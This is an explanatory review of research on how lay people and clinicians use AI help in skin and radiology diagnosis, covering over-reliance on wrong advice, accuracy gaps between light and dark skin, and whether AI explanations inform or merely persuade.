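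An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnosis adds no new evidence, but the doctor may take its agreement as confirmation. The classifiers in the dermatology study received only the photograph, so the doctor's diagnosis could not influence their output. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before consulting a chatbot forms it independently, but the chatbot's answer is independent only if it comes before the chatbot receives the doctor's diagnosis. A patient who writes "I think this mole is harmless" before asking for an opinion may influence the answer in the same way.

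### Uncertainty warnings, second opinions and tailoring

Showing the AI's confidence is unlikely to prevent over-reliance by itself. In the dermatology study, lay people in the prediction-only group saw a confidence figure with every diagnosis, and their accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. One of the ordinary designs in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

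People may ignore a percentage or not know what to do with it. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell users plainly, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". In a related approach, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, gives doctors a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Any such warning depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, the warning will appear on the wrong cases.

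A second human opinion avoids that problem, but it uses the time of scarce specialists. The lay people's results give a rough idea of how much. Based on their gains and losses over 12 images, lay people given written explanations changed their answers to match the AI's diagnosis a net 1.8 times each, on average, and only about 0.4 of those changes were to a wrong diagnosis. If every change led to a review, about three reviews in four would confirm that the AI was right. Cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start would not be reviewed, because the person's answer would not change.

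Letting users decide when to ask for a colleague's opinion may not work well with a human-first design. When the veterinary radiologists identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the human-first group. The human-first group seems to have treated disagreement with the AI as less of a reason to check because they had already committed to an answer. Automatic requests would avoid this problem, but the software would have to record the user's first answer, which an AI-first system never collects.

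Adapting the software to deferential users is harder still, because it first has to identify them. The researchers could identify them because they knew which of the AI's answers were wrong. A clinic or an app doesn't know this at the time, so it would have to mix in unannounced test cases with established diagnoses. The problems with the study's own label show that two such cases per person would be far too few.

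The people a remedy is meant for may also benefit least from it. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both groups find the high-carbohydrate ingredient. But on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, accuracy rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more (p = 0.002) and only from 3% to 6% among the others, a rise that could be due to chance.

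All these measures are meant to stop people from following bad advice, but ignoring good advice can do as much harm or more. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the predictions with their own judgment properly, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to have a person decide with the AI's help. Lay people and doctors in the dermatology study also rejected many correct diagnoses. Making people more sceptical of every answer would lead them to reject even more, so a trial should report how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

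## Accuracy on light and dark skin

According to the preprint's abstract, AI help that was balanced across skin tones "improved accuracy and reduced diagnostic disparities". The overall results support the claim about accuracy. The reduction in disparities is much less certain, and in an earlier experiment AI help made one disparity worse.

### Why diagnosis is often less accurate on dark skin

Both experiments used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1, the palest skin, to type 6, the darkest. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and four of its six types cover skin he called white. Researchers now use it as a rough measure of skin colour, which they often judge from a photograph, although many dermatologists criticise the scale. Xu and colleagues counted types 1 to 4 as light and 5 and 6 as dark.

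Some diseases look different on dark skin. Groh and colleagues write that the ring-shaped rash of Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on darker skin. Eczema tends to look red on light skin and purple on dark skin. Doctors who have learned to look for redness can miss both, and dermatology textbooks and training programmes include too few examples of dark skin to correct this. In Groh's survey, 67% of primary care doctors and 33% of dermatologists said their training on darker skin had been insufficient. Among primary care doctors with mostly or only white patients, top-3 accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin (p = 0.009).

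In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Eleven found lower accuracy on darker skin, three found higher and two found no significant difference. One condition that was not harder to recognise on darker skin was tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's colour, perhaps because the change stands out more.

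Classifiers also have trouble with skin tones that are uncommon in their training images. Experts had labelled the skin tone in 18,265 of the images that Xu and colleagues collected, and only 13% of those showed dark skin. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. In a collection like this, reducing the error on light skin lowers that average more than six times as much as an equal reduction on dark skin.

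### Training a classifier to hide skin tone

The researchers compared five training methods and chose *conditional domain-adversarial training* for all their classifiers. It adds a second network that predicts skin tone, and works in four repeated steps:

1. The classifier turns a photograph into a feature vector and uses it to predict a diagnosis.
2. The second network receives the feature vector and the correct diagnosis, and predicts whether the skin is light or dark.
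3. The training algorithm adjusts the second network to make its predictions of skin tone more accurate.
4. The algorithm adjusts the classifier to make its diagnoses more accurate and the second network's predictions less accurate.

In the last step, the classifier's weights change to reduce this quantity:

diagnosis error − λ × skin-tone error

The skin-tone error is the second network's error, so the classifier does better on it when its features reveal less about skin tone. λ sets the weight of this error relative to diagnosis, and was 0.218 for the lay people's classifier and 8.388 for the doctors' main one.

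Suppose a classifier detects eczema mainly by redness. In photographs of eczema, redder skin is also more likely to be light, so the second network can use redness to predict skin tone, and the classifier receives a penalty. The penalty is smaller for features such as scaling, which may look more alike across skin tones.

The method is "conditional" because the second network receives the diagnosis as an input. If most melanomas in the collection were on light skin, any feature that identified melanoma would also be a clue to skin tone, and penalizing all such clues would make the classifier less likely to use it. When the second network already has the melanoma diagnosis, that feature doesn't further help it predict skin tone.

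Hiding skin tone does not guarantee equal accuracy, and it could remove useful information, since the meaning of a purple patch may depend on the colour of the skin around it. In testing, though, the method narrowed the gap without lowering overall accuracy:

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, ordinary training | Light–dark gap in points | Balanced accuracy, adversarial training | Light–dark gap in points |
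|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people: melanoma or nevus | 84.5% | 9.1 | 85.0% | 2.1 |
| Doctors: four main diseases or "other" | 45.7% | 14.4 | 47.8% | 5.6 |

These improvements may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose among the five methods partly by how small the gap was, and the preprint doesn't say whether they made that choice on the same images they used for the final test. The doctors' second classifier, which handled the 30 other conditions, still had a balanced accuracy of 15.7% on light skin and 9.2% on dark skin.

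### Whether the gap between skin tones shrank

Without help, lay people were 3.2 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With the AI's help, the gap was 1.7 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as a relative reduction of 46.9%. The doctors' gap in top-1 accuracy fell from about 4.6 to 2.9 points. The figures in the table are adjusted for participants' backgrounds, so lay people's gap without help appears there as 3.3 points.

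| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI | Change | 95% confidence interval for the change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.3 | 1.7 | −1.6 | about −5.0 to 1.8 | 0.356 |
| Doctors | 4.6 | 2.9 | −1.7 | −8.7 to 5.3 | 0.641 |

Neither change is significant in the interaction test, although the lay people's gap was significant before the AI's help (p = 0.007) and not after it (p = 0.166). Pooling the two groups gives an interval of about −4.7 to 1.4 points, which still includes zero.

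The supplement lists the interaction for lay people as +0.6 points, which would mean the gap grew. This is probably a misprint, because the two gaps in the same table imply a change of −1.6 points. The interval given here comes from the standard errors of those gaps, which also reproduce the reported p-value.

A reduction is still plausible, for a simple reason. If people move part of the way towards the AI's answers, and do so equally on light and dark skin, their gap should move the same part of the way towards the AI's gap:

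gap with AI = (1 − w) × people's own gap + w × AI's gap

Here w is the gain in people's accuracy divided by the gain they would need to match the AI. Lay people gained 6.1 of a possible 13.6 points, so w is about 0.45. With an AI that is equally accurate on both skin tones, the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin should fall from 3.3 to 1.8 points. Doctors gained 21.5 of about 68.5 possible points, so w is about 0.31 and their gap should fall from 4.6 to 3.2 points. Both predictions are close to the observed gaps, but the intervals are so wide that many other predictions would fit too.

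Even a definite reduction would not show that the adversarial training caused it, because every participant used a classifier trained that way. The researchers also selected the photographs so that the AI's results would look fair across skin tones. They could have done the same with an ordinary classifier, and participants might then have seen much the same pattern of right and wrong answers. The human results are therefore evidence about help from an AI that appears equally accurate on both skin tones, not about the effect of adversarial training.

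### The earlier experiment with 1,118 doctors

Groh and colleagues had already studied this question with a larger group. The 1,118 participants came from 39 countries and included dermatologists, primary care doctors, 116 dermatologists in training and 154 other doctors. They diagnosed photographs from a set of 364, about a third of which showed dark skin. The main analysis covers participants who completed at least ten diagnoses.

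Every group was less accurate on dark skin before seeing the AI's suggestion:

| | Top-1 gap in points | p | Top-3 gap in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 5 | 0.011 | 3 | 0.117 |
| Dermatologists in training | 5 | 0.114 | 5 | 0.113 |
| Primary care doctors | 3 | 0.006 | 4 | 0.008 |
| Other doctors | 5 | 0.012 | 4 | 0.092 |

Dermatologists were about twice as accurate as primary care doctors overall, but both groups' accuracy was lower on dark skin than on light skin by a similar number of points. The gap was far larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' top-1 accuracy was 20 points lower on dark skin for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea, 18 for atopic dermatitis and 10 for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma.

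Both dermatologists and primary care doctors were also less likely to refer patients with the lymphoma for a biopsy when they had dark skin (p = 0.001 and 0.011, respectively). Dermatologists were more likely to refer patients with dark skin for unnecessary biopsies of atopic dermatitis and pityriasis rosea, neither of which is life-threatening.

The study used two AI systems. One was a real classifier that was right 47% of the time. The researchers made the other, which was right 84% of the time, by changing 65% of the classifier's wrong answers to correct ones. They randomly assigned each doctor to one of the two systems. Both systems were about equally accurate on light and dark skin. On the eight main diseases, the weaker system was right 56% of the time on light skin and 58% on dark skin, and the stronger system was right 84% of the time on light skin and 82% on dark skin.

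The weaker system raised primary care doctors' accuracy but widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 points (p = 0.008 for top-1 accuracy), which would take it from about 3 points unaided to about 8. If the doctors had used the system equally on both skin tones, the formula above predicts a gap of about 2 points. An AI can therefore help one group of patients more even when it is equally accurate for both.

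Groh and colleagues found no significant widening of the accuracy gap between light and dark skin among dermatologists. On top-1 accuracy, the AI's effect on the gap did not differ significantly between dermatologists and primary care doctors (p = 0.227). It did differ on a broader measure that counted the doctor's three diagnoses plus the AI's suggestion if the doctor had added it (p = 0.034). This is some evidence that a doctor's expertise affects which patients benefit from the AI's help, as well as how much the doctor's accuracy improves.

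In MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*, the lead author suggests that primary care doctors may not know whether to rule out a disease on dark skin because they have seen it less often there. Such a doctor could accept a wrong AI suggestion or hesitate over a correct one.

The figures suggest that hesitation was the main cause. Doctors gave up a correct diagnosis in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Even if all of these reversals had involved dark skin, they would explain only about 3 of the 5 points. The rest must come from doctors using correct suggestions less often on dark skin.

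A small difference in how often doctors adopted the AI's answer would be enough to widen the accuracy gap between light and dark skin. For about half of the photographs of the main diseases, the primary care doctor would have been wrong and the weaker system right (87% × 57%). If doctors moved the AI's answer to first place in 22% of those cases on light skin and 12% on dark skin, their accuracy would rise by 11 and 6 points respectively. That matches their average gain of 9 points and the 5-point widening of the gap.

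### Whether the AI's accuracy decides which way the gap moves

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the AI's accuracy. They write that Groh's 84%-accurate system narrowed the gap among primary care doctors, much as their own 79%-accurate system did, while the 47%-accurate system widened it. They call this a "dose-response relationship" and suggest that doctors may accept more of an AI's mistakes as it becomes less accurate, especially on harder cases such as images of dark skin.

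Caution is warranted because the main text of Groh's article doesn't report that the stronger system narrowed the gap, and its abstract says simply that AI help widened the gap for generalists. MIT News also reports that generalists improved more on light skin, without separating the two systems. Four researchers worked on both the 2024 article and the 2026 study, so they may have compared the systems in the original data, but the preprint gives no figures for the comparison.

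The two studies' results may be consistent. Xu and colleagues estimate that the doctors' gap shrank by 1.7 points, but their interval includes a widening of 5.3 points, slightly more than Groh and colleagues found. A rough test of the difference between the two results gives a p-value of about 0.1. The experiments also differed in ways that could matter, such as the feedback Groh's participants received after each photograph.

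The proposed mechanism does not fit well either, since accepting the AI's mistakes can explain only part of the widening. Another possibility is that doctors who see that an AI is usually right stop relying on their own judgment of whether its suggestions are plausible, and so accept its correct answers equally often on both skin tones. With a weaker AI, they have to judge each suggestion themselves, which primary care doctors are less able to do on dark skin.

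The existing data could test both ideas. Groh and colleagues assigned the two systems at random, so comparing how much each one changed the gap between light and dark skin would directly show whether accuracy matters. Xu and colleagues could report how often doctors adopted the AI's correct and incorrect answers for each skin tone.

Later evidence is scarce. Ding and colleagues searched two medical databases in June 2026, and of the 16 studies they included, only Groh's tested AI help. They rated the certainty of the evidence on differences between skin tones as very low. All 16 took place in North America or Europe, and none where most patients have darker skin. Doctors in such places would have more experience with dark skin than with light, so an experiment with them could help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from any real difference in how visible signs of disease are on light and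 dark skin.

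## Why an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation can make people follow the AI more often without helping them notice when it is wrong. The lay people's results allow a rough test of whether this happened. If an explanation informs people, they should accept more of the AI's correct diagnoses but not more of its wrong ones. If it only persuades them, they should accept more of both.

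Psychologists separate these effects with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of correct answers that people accept, F is the share of wrong answers they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they only become more willing to accept any answer, H and F both rise and d′ stays about the same.

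| Form of help | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 78.6% | 44.6% | 0.93 |
| Heat map | 79.5% | 45.3% | 0.94 |
| Similar images | 80.9% | 47.0% | 0.95 |
| Written explanation | 83.4% | 51.1% | 0.94 |

The table assumes that people start at 70% accuracy on both kinds of image, then applies the changes in accuracy that Xu and colleagues report in their preprint. If people started at 50% on the images the AI got wrong, d′ would be lower but still nearly the same for all four forms of help (0.41 to 0.43). So there is no sign that any explanation helped lay people tell good advice from bad. But the comparison between written explanations and the prediction alone has a margin of error of about 0.3, so a modest benefit or harm is possible.

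### What a reader can check

To account for results like these, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the user can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Checking the route takes much less work than finding it, so the drawing helps even if the AI is often wrong.

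Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations. Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were known, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The dermatology study fits the pattern, since both lay people and doctors were less accurate than the AI alone, whichever form of help they had.

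When the classifier misclassified a dysplastic nevus as melanoma, one of the reasons GPT-4V gave was that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay person can confirm this from the photograph, which may feel like checking the diagnosis but only checks the description. To judge the diagnosis, they also need to know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical, what else looks like this, and which signs of melanoma are missing. The ABCDE rule doesn't supply that knowledge. A doctor who knows about dysplastic nevi can consider whether one would explain the same features and, in a clinic, can ask the patient whether the mole has changed.

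Suppose the maze had three exits and the question was which one is closest. A route to one exit doesn't settle this, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest route to each exit, though they did not test this. Diagnosis is similar, because reasons to suspect melanoma don't show that melanoma fits the lesion better than a dysplastic nevus does.

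Every explanation in the dermatology study covered only the predicted diagnosis, including the similar images, which Xu and colleagues favour because they encourage active comparison. Fok and Weld describe a different approach, *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one.

The doctors' results show no more benefit from explained predictions than from bare ones, although doctors should gain more from an explanation if they can check it. The AI's answer itself was useful to them, probably because recognising a disease is easier than thinking of it unprompted. Similarly, Fok and Weld cite research on human groups which found that a group adopts a correct solution only if the members who could not find it know enough to recognise it.

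### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what led a model to its prediction, and *plausible* if its reasons sound sensible to the reader, whether or not the model used them. The study's written explanations could be plausible, but they could not reveal what led the classifier to its prediction, because GPT-4V received only the photograph and the label. If the classifier had responded to a pink tint in the photograph, GPT-4V would still have written about the mole's border and colours.

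In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues warned about explanations added after the fact. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because users get the false impression that they understand the model better.

Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If a person guesses the answer to a problem and then works out a justification, other people can check the justification even though it doesn't describe how the person found the answer. A printout of a large model's weights would be faithful but no help to a doctor. The lay people's results are consistent with this view. Their d′ was no higher with heat maps than with written explanations, even though the software computed the heat maps from the classifier's own workings. This is only weak evidence,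 because heat maps are coarse and may not be very faithful either.

Many chatbots now use the same model to make a diagnosis and explain it. The explanation still may not reflect how the model reached the diagnosis, since a model can produce an answer first and then generate reasons that fit it. Lay readers also have the same difficulty judging a list of signs, whichever model wrote it. The study's findings about persuasion therefore probably apply to these chatbots, but the effect could be larger or smaller.

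The effect could be larger when a single model produces both the diagnosis and the explanation, because one misreading of the photograph can affect both. In the study, GPT-4V analyzed the photograph separately from the classifier. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V may have found few signs to support the label and written a short list, which could have made a careful reader suspicious. A single model that mistakes a shadow for an irregular border may cite that border as a reason for its diagnosis.

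The effect could be smaller with a chatbot, because it can mention doubts and alternatives, which the study's prompt ruled out, and users can ask it what else the spot might be. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's review involved interactive explanations, but the tasks were multiple-choice questions rather than diagnosis from photographs. The dermatology experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

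### Whether an explanation can justify trust in one prediction

Ghassemi, the senior author of the dermatology study, criticised explanation methods in a 2021 article with Oakden-Rayner and Beam. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argued that these methods can be useful for studying a model in general but not for deciding whether to trust it about one patient. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they fall back on intuition. For example, a heat map that is red over a mole might reassure a user, even though it could look the same if the diagnosis were wrong.

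Research on X-rays supports the criticism. Harvard DBMI's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study of how accurately seven heat-map methods located signs of 10 conditions. The Decoder quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, as saying the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The researchers suspect that the maps' coarse grids may be one cause of the underperformance.

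Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI but accept much of this criticism. They reply that the problem mostly concerns images, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own and nobody knows whether the AI recognises the same thing in a highlighted area as a doctor does. In a health record, a glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. This is a good defence of explanations for some medical AI, but the criticism still applies to skin photographs. Written explanations seem to solve the problem by naming features, but in the study those words had no established connection to what the classifier had detected.

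They also argue that misuse is a reason to train users rather than abandon the methods, just as researchers kept using significance tests even though many of them misunderstand p-values. Training is realistic for clinicians, and European regulation already covers it for medical devices. Training people who photograph a mole at home is much harder to arrange. The lay people in the dermatology study had a tutorial on the AI and its explanations, and still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong.

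Other critics argue that medicine already uses drugs whose mechanisms are unknown, so an AI needs only good evidence that it works. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials. But trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Explanations could help developers reject a clinically implausible model before they test it on anyone.

### What an audit of melanoma classifiers found

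*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, an audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, shows how this can happen. The details here come from that preprint; a journal published the research in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Roxana Daneshjou, who co-authored the dermatology study, also worked on the audit.

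The team examined five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generative model made two altered versions, one that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. The researchers trained this model to keep the pictures realistic and change only features that affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing which was which and recorded the differences. Across thousands of images, this showed which features each classifier responded to. If the malignant versions usually had darker lesions, for instance, the classifier was treating darkness as a sign of cancer.

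All five classifiers used features that dermatologists use, especially dark pigmentation. But they also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair and how pink it looked. A pinker image made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to predict a benign lesion, but made the app Scanoma more likely to predict a malignant one. The researchers confirmed both effects by digitally shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Pinkness can depend on the lighting or the camera's colour settings, so the same mole could get different predictions in different photos.

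A heat map would probably have missed the pink tint, because the tint covers the whole picture and highlighting one area doesn't reveal it. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Su-In Lee, who co-led the project, says that heat maps show which regions matter, but that features in dermatology can overlap and appear as different textures and tones.

The audit also found that darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict cancer in ordinary photographs. The method couldn't separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting, but either would be a reason to test the classifiers further on dark skin. Developers can use such findings to fix a classifier, and regulators can ask for tests under different lighting.

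The auditors had advantages that a person with one mole lacks. They knew which features were medically relevant, could look for patterns across many images, and could change a feature to see whether the prediction changed. Even so, the audit was limited to features that the dermatologists noticed and could describe. How often they recorded a feature also did not directly measure how strongly it affected a prediction.

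One of its examples also shows the limits of checking a single prediction. Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment pattern. The dermatologists on the team found the lesion worrying for the same reasons and would have ordered a biopsy. So a prediction can be wrong even when an explanation identifies what influenced the classifier and those influences make medical sense.

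### Fluency and prior knowledge

Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations persuade lay people because they are easy to follow. Readers have to interpret a heat map and carefully compare similar images, but text connects visible features to a diagnosis for them. The researchers think this can create an "illusion of understanding". They also suggest that naming a feature changes what people see, so someone who reads "irregular border" looks again at an ambiguous border and decides it is irregular.

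The experiments measured people's diagnoses and confidence, but did not isolate either of these processes. The researchers prompted GPT-4V for the shortest possible list of bullet points, which fits poorly with the idea that a fluent story persuaded people. And if the text gave people a feeling of understanding, we might expect it to raise their confidence more than the prediction alone did, but the average increase was the same.

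Researchers could test fluency by giving one group the facts as a terse list and another group the same facts as flowing prose. They could also ask participants to rate a lesion's border before and after reading, to find out whether the text changes what people see. The study's questionnaire asked whether the explanations helped participants understand how the AI worked, but the preprint's main text does not compare the answers for different forms of help. If people with written explanations felt they understood more but their d′ was no higher, that would be better evidence of an illusion of understanding.

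In Zewe's press release, Xu contrasts doctors, who already have a diagnosis in mind, with non-experts, who can use the explanation "to form an opinion in the first place". But the lay people's measured losses come from the human-first groups, who chose a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so having a diagnosis in mind was not enough to protect them. Doctors may be better protected because they know more about the diseases, but the experiments did not measure whether they used that knowledge to check the explanations.

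Xu also says that doctors catch bad explanations, but the preprint reports that when the AI was wrong, doctors' accuracy held steady regardless of the explanation's quality. This result doesn't suggest that they were catching the bad ones, although so few of their first diagnoses were correct that a difference would be hard to detect. Asking doctors why they rejected each answer would help distinguish those who found a flaw from those who ignored the explanation.

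## Other experiments with clinicians

The doctors in the dermatology study initially made so few correct diagnoses that their results can't show whether expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes. Other researchers have tested doctors on tasks they usually get right, and some have deliberately given them wrong advice. In the experiment that measured this protection most directly, experience reduced the harm from wrong advice, but much of the harm remained, even among specialists.

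### Who gains most from AI help with skin cancer

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 302 participants from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 primary care doctors. They sorted pigmented lesions into seven types, using dermoscopic images (close-ups that doctors take with a lighted magnifier). They judged each image alone and then again with help. Some saw the AI's percentages for all seven types, some a single probability of cancer, and some a set of similar images. The percentages for all seven types worked better than the similar images, and good AI helped the less expert clinicians most.

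Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, found the same pattern when they pooled ten studies, including Tschandl's. AI help raised clinicians' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, from 74.8% to 81.1%. It raised their specificity, the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared, from 81.5% to 86.1%. Every group improved on both measures:

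| Clinicians | Sensitivity, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI | Average gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8%, 86.5% | 79.2%, 87.2% | 6.4 | 33% |
| Doctors in training | 77.8%, 85.4% | 80.1%, 87.6% | 7.6 | 36% |
| Other clinicians and medical students | 66.3%, 79.3% | 70.1%, 80.9% | 11.9 | 37% |

The last two columns are calculations that give sensitivity and specificity equal weight. The non-specialists gained nearly twice as many points as the dermatologists, but all three groups made roughly a third fewer errors with the AI. So the non-specialists seem to have gained more mainly because they had more errors to fix, not because they used the AI better. The comparison is approximate because the groups come from different mixes of studies.

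PanDerm, a newer AI model, also helped less competent clinicians more. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians sorted dermoscopic images into seven types. Their accuracy rose from 69% without PanDerm's help to 80% with it, about the same as PanDerm alone (81%). The least competent clinicians gained 17 percentage points, the middle group 12 and the most competent 6.

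AI may help non-specialists catch more skin cancers but also lead them to raise more false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but lowered their specificity by 6.3 points. Expert dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, and their specificity held steady or improved. By contrast, lay people in the 2026 dermatology study raised fewer false alarms with AI but caught no more melanomas. Whether an AI makes people more or less cautious probably depends on how suspicious they were to begin with and on where its developers set the threshold for calling a lesion cancer.

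These averages combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show which clinicians resist an AI's mistakes. In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues tested that separately by giving clinicians deliberately faulty AI. According to the abstract, faulty AI "can mislead the entire spectrum of clinicians, including experts".

Experts gain least from good AI and still lose from bad AI. Both results follow if everyone moves part of the way towards the AI's answers, as in the calculation for light and dark skin.

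Suppose using an AI moves everyone's accuracy 30% of the way toward the AI's. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, a novice who starts at 60% gains 7.5 percentage points and an expert who starts at 80% gains 1.5. On cases where the AI is right only 20% of the time, the novice loses 12 points and the expert loses 18. The expert relies on the AI no more than the novice does, but has more correct answers to lose. The fall in accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare how easily an AI misleads people, unless they start at about the same accuracy.

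### Explanations that list what a dermatologist would look for

Only two of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed included explanations, and both used similar images as the explanation. A team led from the German Cancer Research Center has since tested explanations in dermatologists' own vocabulary. Dermatologists annotated training images with the features they use to tell melanomas from nevi, and the classifier learned to detect those features. It names them in text and marks them on the image.

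*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-phase experiment in which these explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI than a conventional system did. The explanations did not make them more accurate. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024), a review from the same centre, describes an experiment of this design in which the AI's predictions raised accuracy and the list of features did not raise it further. If the extra confidence extends to wrong diagnoses, a doctor may skip a biopsy or a second opinion that would have caught the error.

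The team's next experiment did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to judge 16 dermoscopic images each, first with only the AI's prediction and then with its explanation as well. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The classifier alone scored 86.5% on the team's own test images and 76.9% on images from an outside source.

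A gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. A test that counts only how many improved and how many got worse, ignoring by how much, gives a p-value of about 0.08. A bigger problem is that the explanations always came in the second phase, on the same images as the first. No group saw the plain prediction twice, so a second look at the images could account for some or all of the gain.

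If the gain is real, the primary care doctors in the 2026 study might not have shared it for several reasons. The dermatologists already knew what each listed feature meant and how much weight to give it. Their task, choosing between melanoma and nevus, was easier, and they worked from magnified images that show structures an ordinary photograph doesn't. The explanations they saw, unlike GPT-4V's, came from the classifier itself, which had learned the features from experts.

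That last difference may be smaller than it looks. To make the 2025 classifier more accurate on new images, the researchers added an output layer trained partly on images without expert annotations. This may have weakened the connection between the diagnosis and the features listed in the explanation.

The two results are also statistically compatible. The 2026 study's experiment with doctors was far too small to detect an improvement of 2.8 points, which is within its margin of error.

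Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The dermatologists looked at more separate points in an image when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. This is some of the only direct evidence that experts examine a case more closely when an AI contradicts them. But the difficulty of the case may explain part of the pattern, because the dermatologists also looked at more points in complex lesions, and people disagree with an AI more often on those.

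Patients and physicians may want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study based on clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the AI's answer. For a mole, that might be "the prediction would have been nevus if the border were even". Satisfaction is a weak guide to design, though, because the dermatologists in the 2024 experiment became more trusting without becoming more accurate.

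### Wrong advice about X-rays and mammograms

Radiologists are good subjects for testing whether clinicians can resist an AI's errors, because they can do much of their ordinary work from the image alone and are usually right.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

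| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. Moderate experience made little difference. All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an evaluation with a good AI would not have shown the difference between them.

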